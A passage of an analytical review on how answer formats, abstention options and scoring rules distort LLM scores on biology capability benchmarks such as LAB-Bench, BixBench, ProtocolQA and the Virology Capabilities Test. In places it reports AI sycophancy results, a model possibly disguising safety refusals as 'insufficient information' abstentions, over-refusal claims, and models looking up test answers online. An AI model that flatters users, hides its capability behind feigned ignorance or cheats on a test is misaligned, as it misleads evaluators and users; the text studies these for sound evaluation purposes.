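Such a calculation fairly describes what the model did, but it is not a fair test of whether the model can judge its own confidence, because nobody told it about the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore proposes stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. A model given the rule can adjust to it, and evaluators can compare models at several thresholds. The choice of threshold is still somewhat arbitrary. Ideally it would reflect the harm from a wrong answer, but the paper acknowledges that this differs between users and tasks. If an evaluator publishes both coverage and accuracy, readers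 can at least apply their own penalty, since the share of wrong answers is coverage minus accuracy.

### When the options disappear

Models now do well on much of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues write that some categories are nearly saturated and that models outperform people in others. Their successor benchmark, LABBench2, has 1,912 tasks and replaces multiple choice with open-ended answers in most of the literature categories. Accuracy is 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Removing the answer options explains only part of this drop, because the questions are also new and the setting is more realistic. In some tasks, for instance, a model has to find the right paper before it can read the figure.

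The names of the two versions can be confused. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which presents a system for bioinformatics, reports using LAB-Bench2 but describes 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. That description fits the original LAB-Bench much better. Comparing the result with others requires knowing which version the developers ran.

An open-ended question has no answer option for abstaining, so the evaluator has to tell the model that it may decline. *EMBL AI Librarian* did this with 91 questions from LitQA2, the LAB-Bench category on facts that appear only in the full text of a particular paper. The agent was told to answer from the retrieved evidence or abstain if that evidence was insufficient. With web search, GPT-5.4 answered 92.3% of the questions, and 76.2% of those answers were correct (its precision). Without any retrieval, it answered every question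 and got 17.6% right. The model thus abstained on some questions when it had evidence and on none when it had no evidence, which is the reverse of what one would want, perhaps partly because the instruction referred to retrieved evidence.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses LitQA2 to test formal and tacit knowledge, but plots only accuracy, with confidence intervals, for models with and without access to the papers. Low accuracy without access could mean that a model abstained on most questions or that it invented answers to them. The difference matters for safety assessments because a novice would learn from an abstention that he needs another source, but might waste weeks on a false lead if the model invented an answer.

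### BixBench: one analysis, three scores

BixBench, from FutureHouse and collaborators, tests whether an AI agent can analyse biological data. An agent is a model that works in several steps and can use tools such as a programming environment. The agent receives a real dataset, runs an analysis in a computational notebook and answers questions about the result. Version 1.5 has 205 questions across 54 such scenarios.

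BixBench has three scoring regimes. In the open-ended regime, a model grader compares the agent's written answer with an expert's solution and marks it right or wrong. The other two regimes convert the written answer into a choice from a list, one with an "insufficient information" option and one without. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) reported results for their agent, Deep Research, in all three.

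| Regime | Score | Right answers out of 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 48.8% | 100 |
| Options, with abstention | 55.1% | 113 |
| Options, without abstention | 64.4% | 132 |

The agent's analyses are the same in every row. The agent writes an answer, and a separate language model then picks the option. The 15.6-point difference between the first and last rows therefore does not measure the agent's skill in data analysis.

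Guessing could account for nearly all of the difference. If the second model picks the right option whenever its written answer was right and otherwise chooses blindly among four, its expected score is 48.8% + 51.2% × 0.25 = 61.6%, about six questions short of the actual result. Some of the 32 additional right answers may reflect correct work, because a written answer that the grader rejected for its rounding or wording can still be closest to the right option. In other cases the wrong written answer will match a wrong option, and the model will pick that option instead of guessing. The calculation does not show how often each of these happened, only that one need not assume any hidden ability to explain the 64.4%.

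The abstention option removes 19 of the 32 additional right answers, because the second model can now decline when no option fits and so makes fewer lucky guesses. Judging how well it used the option also requires its coverage, the share of questions it answered. If it abstained on 20 questions, nearly all of those abstentions replaced a right answer. If it abstained on 76, losing 19 right answers is the expected result of giving up blind guesses, and the abstentions were sensible.

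In the original BixBench conversion procedure, the second model receives the agent's written answer, the options and the notebook with the completed analysis. Weidener and colleagues supplied only the written answer and the options, following a simplified practice that others had already used. They wanted to keep variations in the notebook from affecting the choice of option.

In an invented example, a question asks how many genes respond to a change in temperature. The agent's notebook contains the correct result, 214, but its answer reads "roughly 200 genes". The options are 41, 187, 214 and 352. With the notebook, the second model can find 214 and choose correctly. If it sees only the answer, 187 and 214 are about equally close, and it has to guess or abstain. The original procedure gives credit for the analysis even if the agent reported it badly, but the second model may do some of the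 interpretation itself. The simplified procedure grades something closer to what a user of the agent would have read.

Weidener and colleagues report that their agent scored 14 to 26 points above existing baselines. For the multiple-choice results, this margin is meaningful only if the same conversion was used for the baselines. The open-ended score depends less on these choices, but the model that grades the answers also makes errors.

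Scores have since risen a great deal. According to *Speak to a Protein* (2025), frontier models originally scored about 17% on the open-ended version, partly because of faults in the benchmark. On BixBench-Verified-50, which the paper used instead, its own system scored 78.5% and the leading one 88.7%. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* claims that its developers' system correctly answered 169 of the main benchmark's 205 questions (82.4%). Comparing this with Deep Research's results requires knowing which regime was used, since Deep Research scored 48.8% under one and 64.4% under another.

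*BixBench3* (2026) drops both the answer options and the grader, and instead uses a program to compare the agent's output with that of a published study. Each task must prescribe the method, because a valid alternative could produce a different output and lose points. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can carry out a given analysis, but no longer whether it can choose one.

### A model that never saw the data

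Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from an abstention option in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*. They gave BixBench questions to two language models without the datasets, the notebooks or any analysis. A vote among 32 responses decided the answer to each question. Qwen3-32B scored 38.5% with four options. Adding "Insufficient information to answer the question" as a fifth lowered its score to 3.4%, or seven of 205 questions.

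The accuracy of 3.4% comes mainly from low coverage, since the model knew as much as before. It abstained in 89.5% of its individual responses, and the vote strengthened the effect, because a question counts as an abstention when most of its 32 responses abstain, even if some of the others are right. About 4.8% of the individual responses were correct. With a coverage of 10.5%, this implies a precision of roughly 46%, somewhat higher than when the model was forced to answer every question.

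Jin and colleagues regard the result as severe over-refusal, caused by excessive caution learned in safety training. For many of these questions, however, abstaining seems the right response. One asks for the *p*-value of a chi-square test on the association between BCG vaccination and the severity of COVID-19, which nobody can calculate without the data. The model's score of 38.5% without the abstention option was above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could sometimes infer a plausible answer from its general knowledge or from the options, but this is not the skill BixBench was designed to measure.

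Their own method uses a small additional network to decide when to accept an abstention and when to ask again. On later attempts, the prompt removes the abstention option and requires a concrete answer. This raised the score to 16.3% for Qwen3-32B and 23.4% for DeepSeek-8B. Both scores fall within the range of 14.6% to 25.4% that Jin and colleagues calculate for random guessing on 205 five-option questions. The higher accuracy is weak evidence that the method recovers knowledge, because forbidding abstention and picking letters at random would score about as well.

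### Abstentions and refusals

BixBench uses the name "MCQ with refusal" for multiple-choice questions with an added option for insufficient information. Choosing that option is an abstention, not a safety refusal, and the difference matters when the result is used to judge what a model could contribute to misuse. A model that abstains either does not know the answer or is not sure enough of it. A safety refusal reflects the model's unwillingness to help, so the model may still know the answer, and a user who gets around the refusal could obtain it.

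A hypothetical model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, abstains on 20 and refuses 10. Its score depends on which responses the evaluator leaves out.

| Accounting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions and refusals both count as wrong | 50 / 100 | 50.0% |
| Refusals left out | 50 / 90 | 55.6% |
| Abstentions left out | 50 / 80 | 62.5% |
| Both left out | 50 / 70 | 71.4% |

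For estimating capability, leaving out only the refusals is usually the most sensible of the four options. An abstention belongs in the denominator because the user has received no answer and would probably not have received a reliable one. Counting a refusal as wrong understates the capability of a cautious model.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives accuracy with and without refusals for World-Class Biology, a test of advanced biology with written answers. Beam was right in 37.9% of its responses and refused in 4.9%. Excluding refusals, its accuracy was 39.8%. With 96 questions and three attempts at each, this corresponds to about 109 right answers out of 288 responses, or out of 274 after excluding the 14 refusals. Beam rose from eighth to sixth among 13 models when refusals were excluded, but the change in rank means little because several models were within a point of it.

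The figure of 39.8% rests on the assumption that Beam would have done as well on the 14 questions it refused as on the others. Its score would have been 42.7% if it had answered all 14 correctly and 37.9% if it had answered none correctly. This range is more informative than a single percentage. The refusals hardly matter here, because even the upper limit is below the 47.9% of Kimi K3, the leading model.

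Frequent refusals can change a model's accuracy a great deal. Suppose a test has 60 routine questions and 40 about pathogens. A model refuses all 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its accuracy is 45% if refusals count as wrong and 75% if they are excluded. The second figure describes only the routine questions, although the evaluator probably wanted to know about the pathogens. If the model had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 45% to 85%. Another model that answers all 100 questions and scores 70% may well be more capable, even though 70% is lower than 75%, because its score includes the pathogen questions. Reflection also warns that accuracy without refusals may cover different questions for different models, and recommends reading it together with the raw accuracy and the refusal rate.

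In small tests, a single refusal can shift the result. One of Beam's five failures in the DNA fragment task was a refusal. Excluding it raises the pass rate from 82.1% to 85.2%.

The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. For World-Class Biology, Reflection counted only explicit statements that the model was unwilling to answer. BioTIER, a test of whether models decline the right requests, also counted responses that replaced the requested information with general background or safer alternatives. Under Reflection's definition, a deliberately vague answer to a sensitive question is counted as wrong, not as a refusal. If Beam gave such answers on World-Class Biology, the 4.9% refusal rate is too low and the range above is too narrow.

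Multiple choice makes the problem worse. A model can refuse a question by choosing "insufficient information", which looks the same as an honest abstention. Jin and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-32B does something like this, but it can't be confirmed from the answer letters alone. An evaluator could check by reading the model's reasoning, where available, or by running the same questions on a version without safety training. The second approach would also measure what is otherwise assumed about refused questions. That measurement is particularly relevant to an open-weight model such as Beam, because users can try to train the refusals away.

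## One set of protocol questions in two formats: ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA, the troubleshooting category of LAB-Bench, gives a model a common laboratory protocol with a serious error inserted. The question describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. In the original version, the model chooses from a list of possible fixes. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions to require a short written answer, a format it considers harder and more realistic.

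Comparing scores on the two versions of the same questions should show how much the answer options affect performance. The published ProtocolQA scores give only a rough estimate, because they come from different models and different experts. Researchers have made more careful comparisons with other benchmarks.

### What the options contribute

In an invented question in the style of ProtocolQA, a student purifies plasmid DNA from bacteria using a routine 20-step protocol. The DNA sticks to a small silica column, a wash removes impurities, and a final buffer releases the DNA. One step reads "dilute the wash concentrate with water". The student follows the protocol and gets almost no DNA. What should she change?

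- A. Grow the bacteria for longer.
- B. Dilute the wash concentrate with ethanol.
- C. Spin the column for longer before adding the final buffer.
- D. Store the purified DNA at a lower temperature.

The answer is B. Ethanol keeps the DNA on the column, so a wash made with water rinses it away.

As in the PCR item, a model can eliminate an option (D, since storage cannot explain DNA that was missing from the start) or identify the right one without having found the error. Many models could probably state that these washes contain ethanol if asked directly, but may not use that fact when processing 20 steps, most of which are fine. The options reduce the search to four candidates. They also show that the answer needs only one change to one reagent, not an explanation of the chemistry or a redesign of the experiment.

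Without the options, the model has to find the faulty step and decide what kind of answer to give. Several answers are defensible, and a grader has to decide which of them earn the point. "Wash with 70% ethanol instead" is a different fix that would probably also work. "The wash is stripping the DNA off the column" is a correct diagnosis but does not include a fix. "Warm the final buffer before use" is common advice for improving yield, but it would not fix this experiment.

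### OpenAI's 108 questions

In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the human baseline comes from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, who answered the questions in the same open-ended format as the models. The median expert scored 42%, and the "consensus" of the experts scored 54%. OpenAI does not explain how it formed the consensus, but it presumably combined the answers of several experts, which would cancel out some individual mistakes. The two baselines are about 13 questions apart, and a model that scored 48% would beat the median expert but not the consensus.

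All the models in OpenAI's comparison scored below both baselines. The best was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in April 2025.

On the original multiple-choice questions, human experts scored 79% and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 81%. The later and generally stronger o3 stayed below 42% on the open-ended version, about half of o1-preview's score with options. Experts' scores were also 25 to 37 points lower without options, depending on the baseline. Lucky guesses explain little of the difference, since the usual correction for guessing would lower 79% only to 72%, even if each question had just four options.

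On the multiple-choice version, o1-preview matched the experts, but even o3 scored below the median expert when the options were removed. This suggests that removing the options lowers models' scores more than people's, though the comparison is loose because different experts took the two versions and the models may have had different tools.

Two other tests in the same model card show a similar pattern. On a private multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%. TroubleshootingBench has 156 open-ended questions about protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. All the models scored below the 80th-percentile expert on it, who scored 36.4%. The two tests used different questions and experts, so the format may not explain the different results. Still, a reader who saw only the multiple-choice result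 could conclude that the models troubleshoot better than most experts.

OpenAI does not state how it graded the short answers to ProtocolQA. For a different test in the model card, with long answers about biological risk, it names the model that graded the answers and describes checking that model's agreement with an expert. Without similar information about ProtocolQA, readers cannot tell whether "the wash is the problem" would have counted as correct, or whether the same grader scored the experts' and the models' answers. If a person graded one group and a model graded the other, part of the gap between their scores could come from the grading.

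Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three model reports against the STREAM reporting standard. They praised OpenAI's o3 report for stating very clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to this test. But none of the three reports included an example question from any benchmark, so readers could not see what a rewritten question and its reference answer looked like.

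ProtocolQA uses published protocols, so a model that can search the web might find the original and look for the difference, or find the question itself with its answer. OpenAI therefore blocks certain websites, uses a classifier to flag possible cheating and has people review the flagged cases. This should catch a model that looks up the answer during the test, but not one that saw the protocol in training. TroubleshootingBench avoids both problems by using protocols that are not online. Experts who adapted a protocol from a publication had to change at least several steps significantly.

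OpenAI was still using the same 108 questions in 2026, which makes progress easier to follow as long as the grading has not changed. It used them to assess GPT-5.5, and again in June in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training in the life sciences, did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on ProtocolQA. It scored 63.2% on Labwork Bench, a newer test based on proprietary data from real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

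### When a model lists every possible fault

Scientists often ask for several suggestions when an experiment fails, and models tend to provide them. This is useful in the laboratory, but in a test it makes a model more likely to include the right answer by chance. If a model guesses at random which of the 20 steps in the plasmid protocol is wrong, naming one step gives it a 5% chance of being right. Naming five raises the chance of including the wrong step to 25%, the same as guessing on a four-option question, and naming ten raises it to 50%.

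Whether the longer list earns the point depends on the grader. Chandak and colleagues instructed their model grader to allow a response to contain more than the reference answer, including "additional possible correct answers", as long as it covers everything in the reference. This is sensible when a response is just more specific than the reference. But they also told the grader to check only for a match, not whether the response is correct, so a response with one right suggestion and four wrong ones might well pass.

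ProtocolQA2, the successor in LABBench2, ends each of its 125 questions with a request to return only a single important error. Laurent and colleagues added this request because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. With only one answer allowed, a model that picks a step at random in the 20-step example is back to a 5% chance of being right.

ProtocolQA2 asks what is wrong with a protocol, which works only if the protocol has one error that clearly stands out. Laurent and colleagues therefore told the question writers to introduce a change, such as a different incubation temperature, that would unambiguously cause the experiment to fail. OpenAI's version is slightly different because its questions ask how to fix the error. A model that answers "the wash buffer should not be made with water" has found the error in the plasmid protocol, but has not quite said how to fix it.

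When a question asks for only one error, a model whose second suggestion would always be right scores zero, the same as a model with no useful suggestions, although a scientist with time for two attempts would find the first model very helpful. An evaluator could instead ask for a ranked list of three and report how often the right answer comes first and how often it appears at all. The second figure would need its own chance level, which is 15% in the example. Evaluators who ask for one error also need a rule for responses that list several. They could count only the first item or mark the whole response wrong, but the second rule partly measures whether the model follows instructions.

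### Why LABBench2 is harder

Laurent and colleagues found that scores dropped by 26 to 46 percentage points between LAB-Bench and LABBench2. Removing the answer options explains only part of this drop, and the table shows what else changed.

| Category | LAB-Bench | LABBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from papers | Multiple choice | Written answers; most questions are new |
| Figures and tables | Multiple choice about an image in the prompt | Written answers; all questions are new, and by default the model must first find the paper |
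| Databases | Multiple choice | New questions about more databases and more obscure entries |
| Protocols | Multiple choice | Longer protocols, some supplied as PDFs; the model must name one error |
| Cloning | Multiple choice about one aspect of a project | The model designs the complete procedure |

The figure and table questions come in three variants, in which the model receives an image of the figure, receives the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. Performance falls at each step. All three variants require written answers, so removing answer options doesn't explain the drops. On questions about DNA sequences, models similarly do slightly better when the sequence is in the prompt than when it is in a file, and very poorly when they must retrieve it from a database.

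Some differences between these settings do not reflect the model's scientific ability. GPT-5.2 Pro scored artificially low on the file version of the sequence tasks because OpenAI's interface did not accept the file types.

Measuring the effect of the format alone requires the same questions and materials in both versions. Some questions in the new literature category are reworded versions of old ones. Comparing models on only those questions would come closer to isolating that effect, but the rewording might make a question easier or harder.

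### The same questions with and without options

Chandak and colleagues made this kind of comparison. In their method, which they call answer matching, a model grader compares each written answer with the reference answer. To find out how well this works, they compared it and several alternatives with a trusted verdict on each written answer. They measured agreement with a statistic called Scott's π:

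π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This has the same form as the correction for guessing. The expected agreement is how often two graders would agree by chance, given how many answers each accepts. It equals *m*² + (1 − *m*)², where *m* is the share of answers a grader marks as correct, averaged over the two graders.

The correction matters because a useless grader can have high raw agreement. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and a grader accepts every answer, the grader's raw agreement with the correct grades is 70%. But *m* is 85%, the expected agreement is 74.5%, and π is −0.18, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

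Chandak and colleagues started with hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, because software can reliably check the written answers. The table shows how well each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with that check.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| The model chooses from the options | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Cloze test (most probable answer wording) | 0.07 |
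| DeepSeek-V3 grades the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters compares the written answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the written answer with the reference | 0.98 |

The figure for multiple choice is low because choosing the right option is a poor guide to whether the model can produce the answer, not because the software misread the letters. In 85% of the disagreements, the model received credit for its multiple-choice answer although its written answer was wrong.

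A very small model was almost as good at answer matching as DeepSeek-V3, which has about 400 times as many parameters. This makes sense because the grader only has to compare two answers, not solve the problem. Without a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 had to work out whether the response was correct, and its agreement fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

Judging each option separately produced an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it reached the wrong verdict on roughly 28% of the questions (π = 0.43). It wrongly gave credit about as often as it wrongly withheld it, so the errors cancelled out in the average. The method might do for a rough overall score, but not for finding out which questions a model can answer.

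The cloze test did worst, with agreement barely above chance. O'Brien and colleagues used the same type of test to check whether filtering had removed biological knowledge. The result does not discredit their finding, because the test gives the model no opportunity to calculate, which is a much greater handicap in mathematics than in recalling a fact about a virus. But the result is another reason not to treat a low cloze score as proof that a model cannot produce an answer.

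Many answers to GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are in words, so software cannot check them in the same way. For each benchmark, two of the researchers therefore graded about 800 responses from four models by hand, often using web searches and calculators. After the filtering described earlier, 126 GPQA Diamond questions and 493 MMLU-Pro questions remained. On these, recent large models from DeepSeek and Meta agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models agreed almost as closely. Leading models that graded without a reference answer were less reliable. In more than 80% of their errors, they accepted responses that people had rejected.

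These results support using model graders for questions with one correct answer, but Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not apply to questions with several distinct correct answers. The human graders also compared each response with the reference, because they were not experts in every subject. A high π therefore shows that the model grader agreed with people making the same comparison, but not that it would accept a correct answer missing from the reference.

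ProtocolQA may well contain such questions. In the plasmid example, a grader whose reference answer is "dilute the concentrate with ethanol" might reject "use 70% ethanol instead", even though that fix would probably also get the student her DNA. Chandak and colleagues suggest supplying a list of correct answers in such cases. For ProtocolQA, an evaluator could have experts read a sample of the rejected responses and add any working fixes to the list.

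### Changes in ranking

Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models and found that removing the answer options affected some models' scores more than others and changed their ranking, so multiple choice may not show which model is best. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking when they had to write their answers. WizardLM and Llama 4 Scout fell in the GPQA Diamond ranking. Several smaller commercial models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose. Chandak and colleagues think these models plausibly rose because developers optimise them for conversation, but they did not test this explanation.

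The choice of grader mattered much less. With DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B as the grader, the rankings changed slightly, but none of the changes were statistically significant. Small differences in score are hard to interpret because, with 126 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of almost nine points either way.

One MMLU-Pro question shows how options can change a model's response without improving it. The question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands slowly at a constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma-3 27B considered only the gas and calculated about 2.9 joules per kelvin. When it had ten options, it made the same mistake, found no match and chose the closest value, 3.2. The correct option was the only one without a unit, but Gemma did not use this clue.

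According to Chandak and colleagues, models often try to solve a multiple-choice problem first, then look for their answer among the options. If it isn't there, they start again or go through the options one by one. As a result, all the models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options. Answer matching therefore cost no more overall than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, and it cost less with Llama 4 Scout.

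Cost is thus no longer a strong argument for multiple choice with models that reason in writing. Resistance to manipulation is still a strong argument, because a model's wording cannot sway a program that only matches letters. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting both scores, which would raise suspicion about a model that does well only with a model grader.

### When scores rise without options

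Removing the options does not always lower the score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions from a general-knowledge test and several tests of safety-related behaviour, each with and without answer options. Each model answered every question both directly and through a procedure that combined three answers. The choice of method made little difference to the overall results, and the table gives the combined scores.

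| Test | Questions | With options | Without options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |
| Factual questions about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

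On MMLU, as expected, all five models did better with options, by 7 to 11 points. Part of the difference arose because three of the 50 questions referred to the options in their wording and made little sense without them. When the models answered directly, excluding these questions reduced the advantage of multiple choice from 8.8 points to 6.0. The three questions accounted for 8 of the net 22 correct responses that multiple choice gained. An evaluator who converts a benchmark automatically and doesn't read the converted questions could easily mistake wrong answers to such questions for a lack of knowledge.

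BBQ asks about short passages involving people from different social groups. Some of the passages do not contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. With written answers, accuracy rose even more on the 28 questions that the passage does answer, from 91.1% to 99.3%. This suggests that having more room for caution does not fully explain why written answers score better.

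A wrong option can also introduce an answer that a model might not have produced on its own. Gringras suggests this for sycophancy, where multiple choice supplies the flattering answer, while a model that writes freely would have to come up with it. Similarly, in a protocol question, a model might notice the missing ethanol on its own but choose an option recommending a longer spin because that is common advice for low yields. The experiment does not establish whether this caused any of the differences.

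The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the format, because the grading differed too. Software read the letters in the multiple-choice version, while a language model graded the written answers, so a lenient grader could also have raised the scores on the version without options. Gringras had a language model re-examine 30 of the written BBQ answers and found no sign of leniency, but the sample was small and the check was also automated.

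The ranking on the sycophancy questions also changed with the format. GPT-5.2 appeared less sycophantic with answer options, scoring 57.1% compared with 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus appeared less sycophantic without them, scoring 75.0% compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

Gringras did not compare the formats on chemical or biological knowledge. ProtocolQA is more like MMLU than a bias test because it has correct answers, which a model may recognise more easily than produce. It is therefore reasonable to expect lower scores without options, but the size of the drop is not yet known. Measuring it would require testing the same models on the same 108 questions in both formats, with the same tools, and having experts grade a sample of the written answers.

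## Selecting every correct statement: the Virology Capabilities Test

Requiring written answers, as the later ProtocolQA does, prevents a model from recognising the right fix in a list, but a grader must then decide which answers are correct. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) keeps the list but makes it harder to exploit by requiring the model to select every correct statement. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists several statements. Software can grade the response by comparing the selected letters with the answer key.

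### How SecureBio built the test

Virology research leads to vaccines, but the same skills could help someone misuse a virus. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the organisation wanted the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical help with experiments. Exam questions mostly test recall, while much of what a virologist needs in the laboratory comes from experience and conversations with colleagues. The test covers methods that could be misused, as well as closely related methods. It leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

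Virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web access and dropped the ones the non-experts could answer. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

For the human baseline, each expert answered only questions in their stated areas of expertise. They averaged 22.1%, even with internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because the experts answered different questions, SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on that expert's questions, and o3 outscored 94% of them. On the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the 81st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 75th.

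An average of 22.1% seems very low for specialists in their own field. Dropping the questions that a web search could answer probably lowered it, since internet access helps little with the rest, but the scoring rule explains much of the low average.

### What exact-match scoring demands

The recommended version of the VCT is multiple-response with exact-match scoring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the formula:

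accuracy = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ **1**[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

*N* is the number of items, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for item *i*, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracketed term equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. A response that omits one correct statement or includes one incorrect statement therefore scores 0, the same as a response with everything wrong.

The chance of guessing correctly falls as the number of statements grows. There are 2ᵏ ways to select from *k* statements, or 2ᵏ − 1 if at least one must be selected, and only one of them is correct. In the latter case, a random guess has a 1 in 15 chance (6.7%) of being correct with four statements and a 1 in 1,023 chance (0.1%) with ten.

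A model that knows a great deal can also score low under this rule. If it judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets an item with *k* statements right with probability *p*ᵏ. The table shows this probability for items of different lengths.

| Statements per item | Random guess | 80% of judgements right | 85% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
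| 4 | 6.7% | 41% | 52% | 66% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 38% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 20% | 35% |

With six statements per item, raising accuracy on single statements from 85% to 90% raises the score by 15 points. The number of statements per item matters just as much. A model with 85% accuracy on single statements would score 52% on a test with four statements per item and 20% on one with ten. If a new version of a test changes the number of statements per item, scores will change even if the subject matter is equally difficult.

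The formula also makes the expert score less surprising. If every VCT item had six statements, the experts' score of 22.1% would correspond to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 87%. The model's score is about twice as high, but its accuracy per statement would be only about nine percentage points higher.

These estimates are probably too high, because errors are not independent. Someone who understands why an experiment failed will tend to judge all the statements correctly, and someone who misunderstands it will get several wrong. Suppose a model understands half of the scenarios perfectly and judges 70% of the statements correctly in the others. It judges 85% of all statements correctly, but with six statements per item it scores 56% instead of the 38% it would score if its errors were independent.

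Human examinations show the same pattern. In *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, Couch, Hubbard and Brassil had biology students judge four statements per question as true or false. The students judged 72.1% of the statements correctly and got all four right on 36% of the questions, compared with the 27% expected if errors were independent.

### One response under several rules

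Partial credit can distinguish a nearly correct response from a useless one, but there are many ways to award it. An invented item from routine laboratory work shows how they differ.

*A student adds a plasmid that carries resistance to ampicillin, an antibiotic, to a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria. She spreads the cells on a plate containing ampicillin. As a control, she spreads cells without the plasmid on an identical plate. By the next day, bacteria cover both plates completely. Which statements are correct?*

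1. Ampicillin that had lost its activity would explain the result.
2. The result shows that most of the cells took up the plasmid.
3. Adding the ampicillin while the agar was still very hot could have caused the problem.
4. Testing the control cells on a plate from a reliable batch would help to find the fault.
5. Using more plasmid would solve the problem.
6. The control shows that the strain cannot grow without the plasmid.

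Of the six statements, 1, 3 and 4 are correct. A model that selects only 1 and 3 has misjudged one statement, number 4. It gets zero under exact match and five sixths of a point under per-statement scoring. Half-point scoring, which *The Relation Between Students' Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics* describes for dental examinations, gives one point for a perfect response, half a point for a response that misjudges one statement, and zero otherwise, so the model would get half a point.

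Another common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly selected statements by the number that are in the model's selection, the answer key, or both. The selection of 1 and 3 scores 2/3. The table adds three other responses.

| Statements selected | Exact match | Half-point | Per statement | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
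| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All six | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Selecting only statement 1 scores higher than selecting everything if each statement is scored separately, but lower by the Jaccard index. Per-statement scoring gives a model credit for each false statement it leaves out, even if it does so only because it selects very little. In this example, a model that selected nothing would get half a point under per-statement scoring.

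The worst scoring rule counts correct selections and ignores wrong ones, since selecting everything then earns full marks. On one question in *INPRESS*, a survey of knowledge about invasive pressure monitoring, 303 respondents averaged 0.82 under this rule and 0.16 when wrong selections reduced their scores.

*Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow et al., 2023) applied about 40 scoring rules to the same examination responses. In 828 responses to sets of five or six true-false statements, students averaged 0.86 when each statement was scored separately, 0.68 with half-point scoring and 0.51 with exact match. The pass mark was 0.6, so the average fell below it only with exact match. One rule with a penalty gave an average of 0.02, which is what deducting a full point for every imperfect response would give (0.512 − 0.488). German dental schools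 have not settled on a common rule, according to *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*.

Couch and colleagues argue against exact match in teaching because it gives no credit for any level of partial understanding, and they cite earlier research that found it makes test scores less reliable. Both points also apply to AI models. A model that is right about five of six statements could help a student a great deal, but a score of zero doesn't show this.

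Exact match still makes sense for AI models because its chance level is close to zero, a model cannot gain by selecting very many or very few statements, and one piece of bad advice can ruin an experiment even if the rest is sound. An evaluator who has kept the selected letters can also easily score each statement separately. Publishing both scores would show whether a model with a low exact-match score is usually almost right or far off.

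### Models that select too few statements

A model can also lose points by selecting too few or too many options. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 language models on questions with several correct options, on subjects such as law, news and biomedicine. The highest exact-match score was o3's 41.8%. GPT-4.1 came second with 40.5% but had a slightly higher Jaccard index (75.2% compared with 73.9%).

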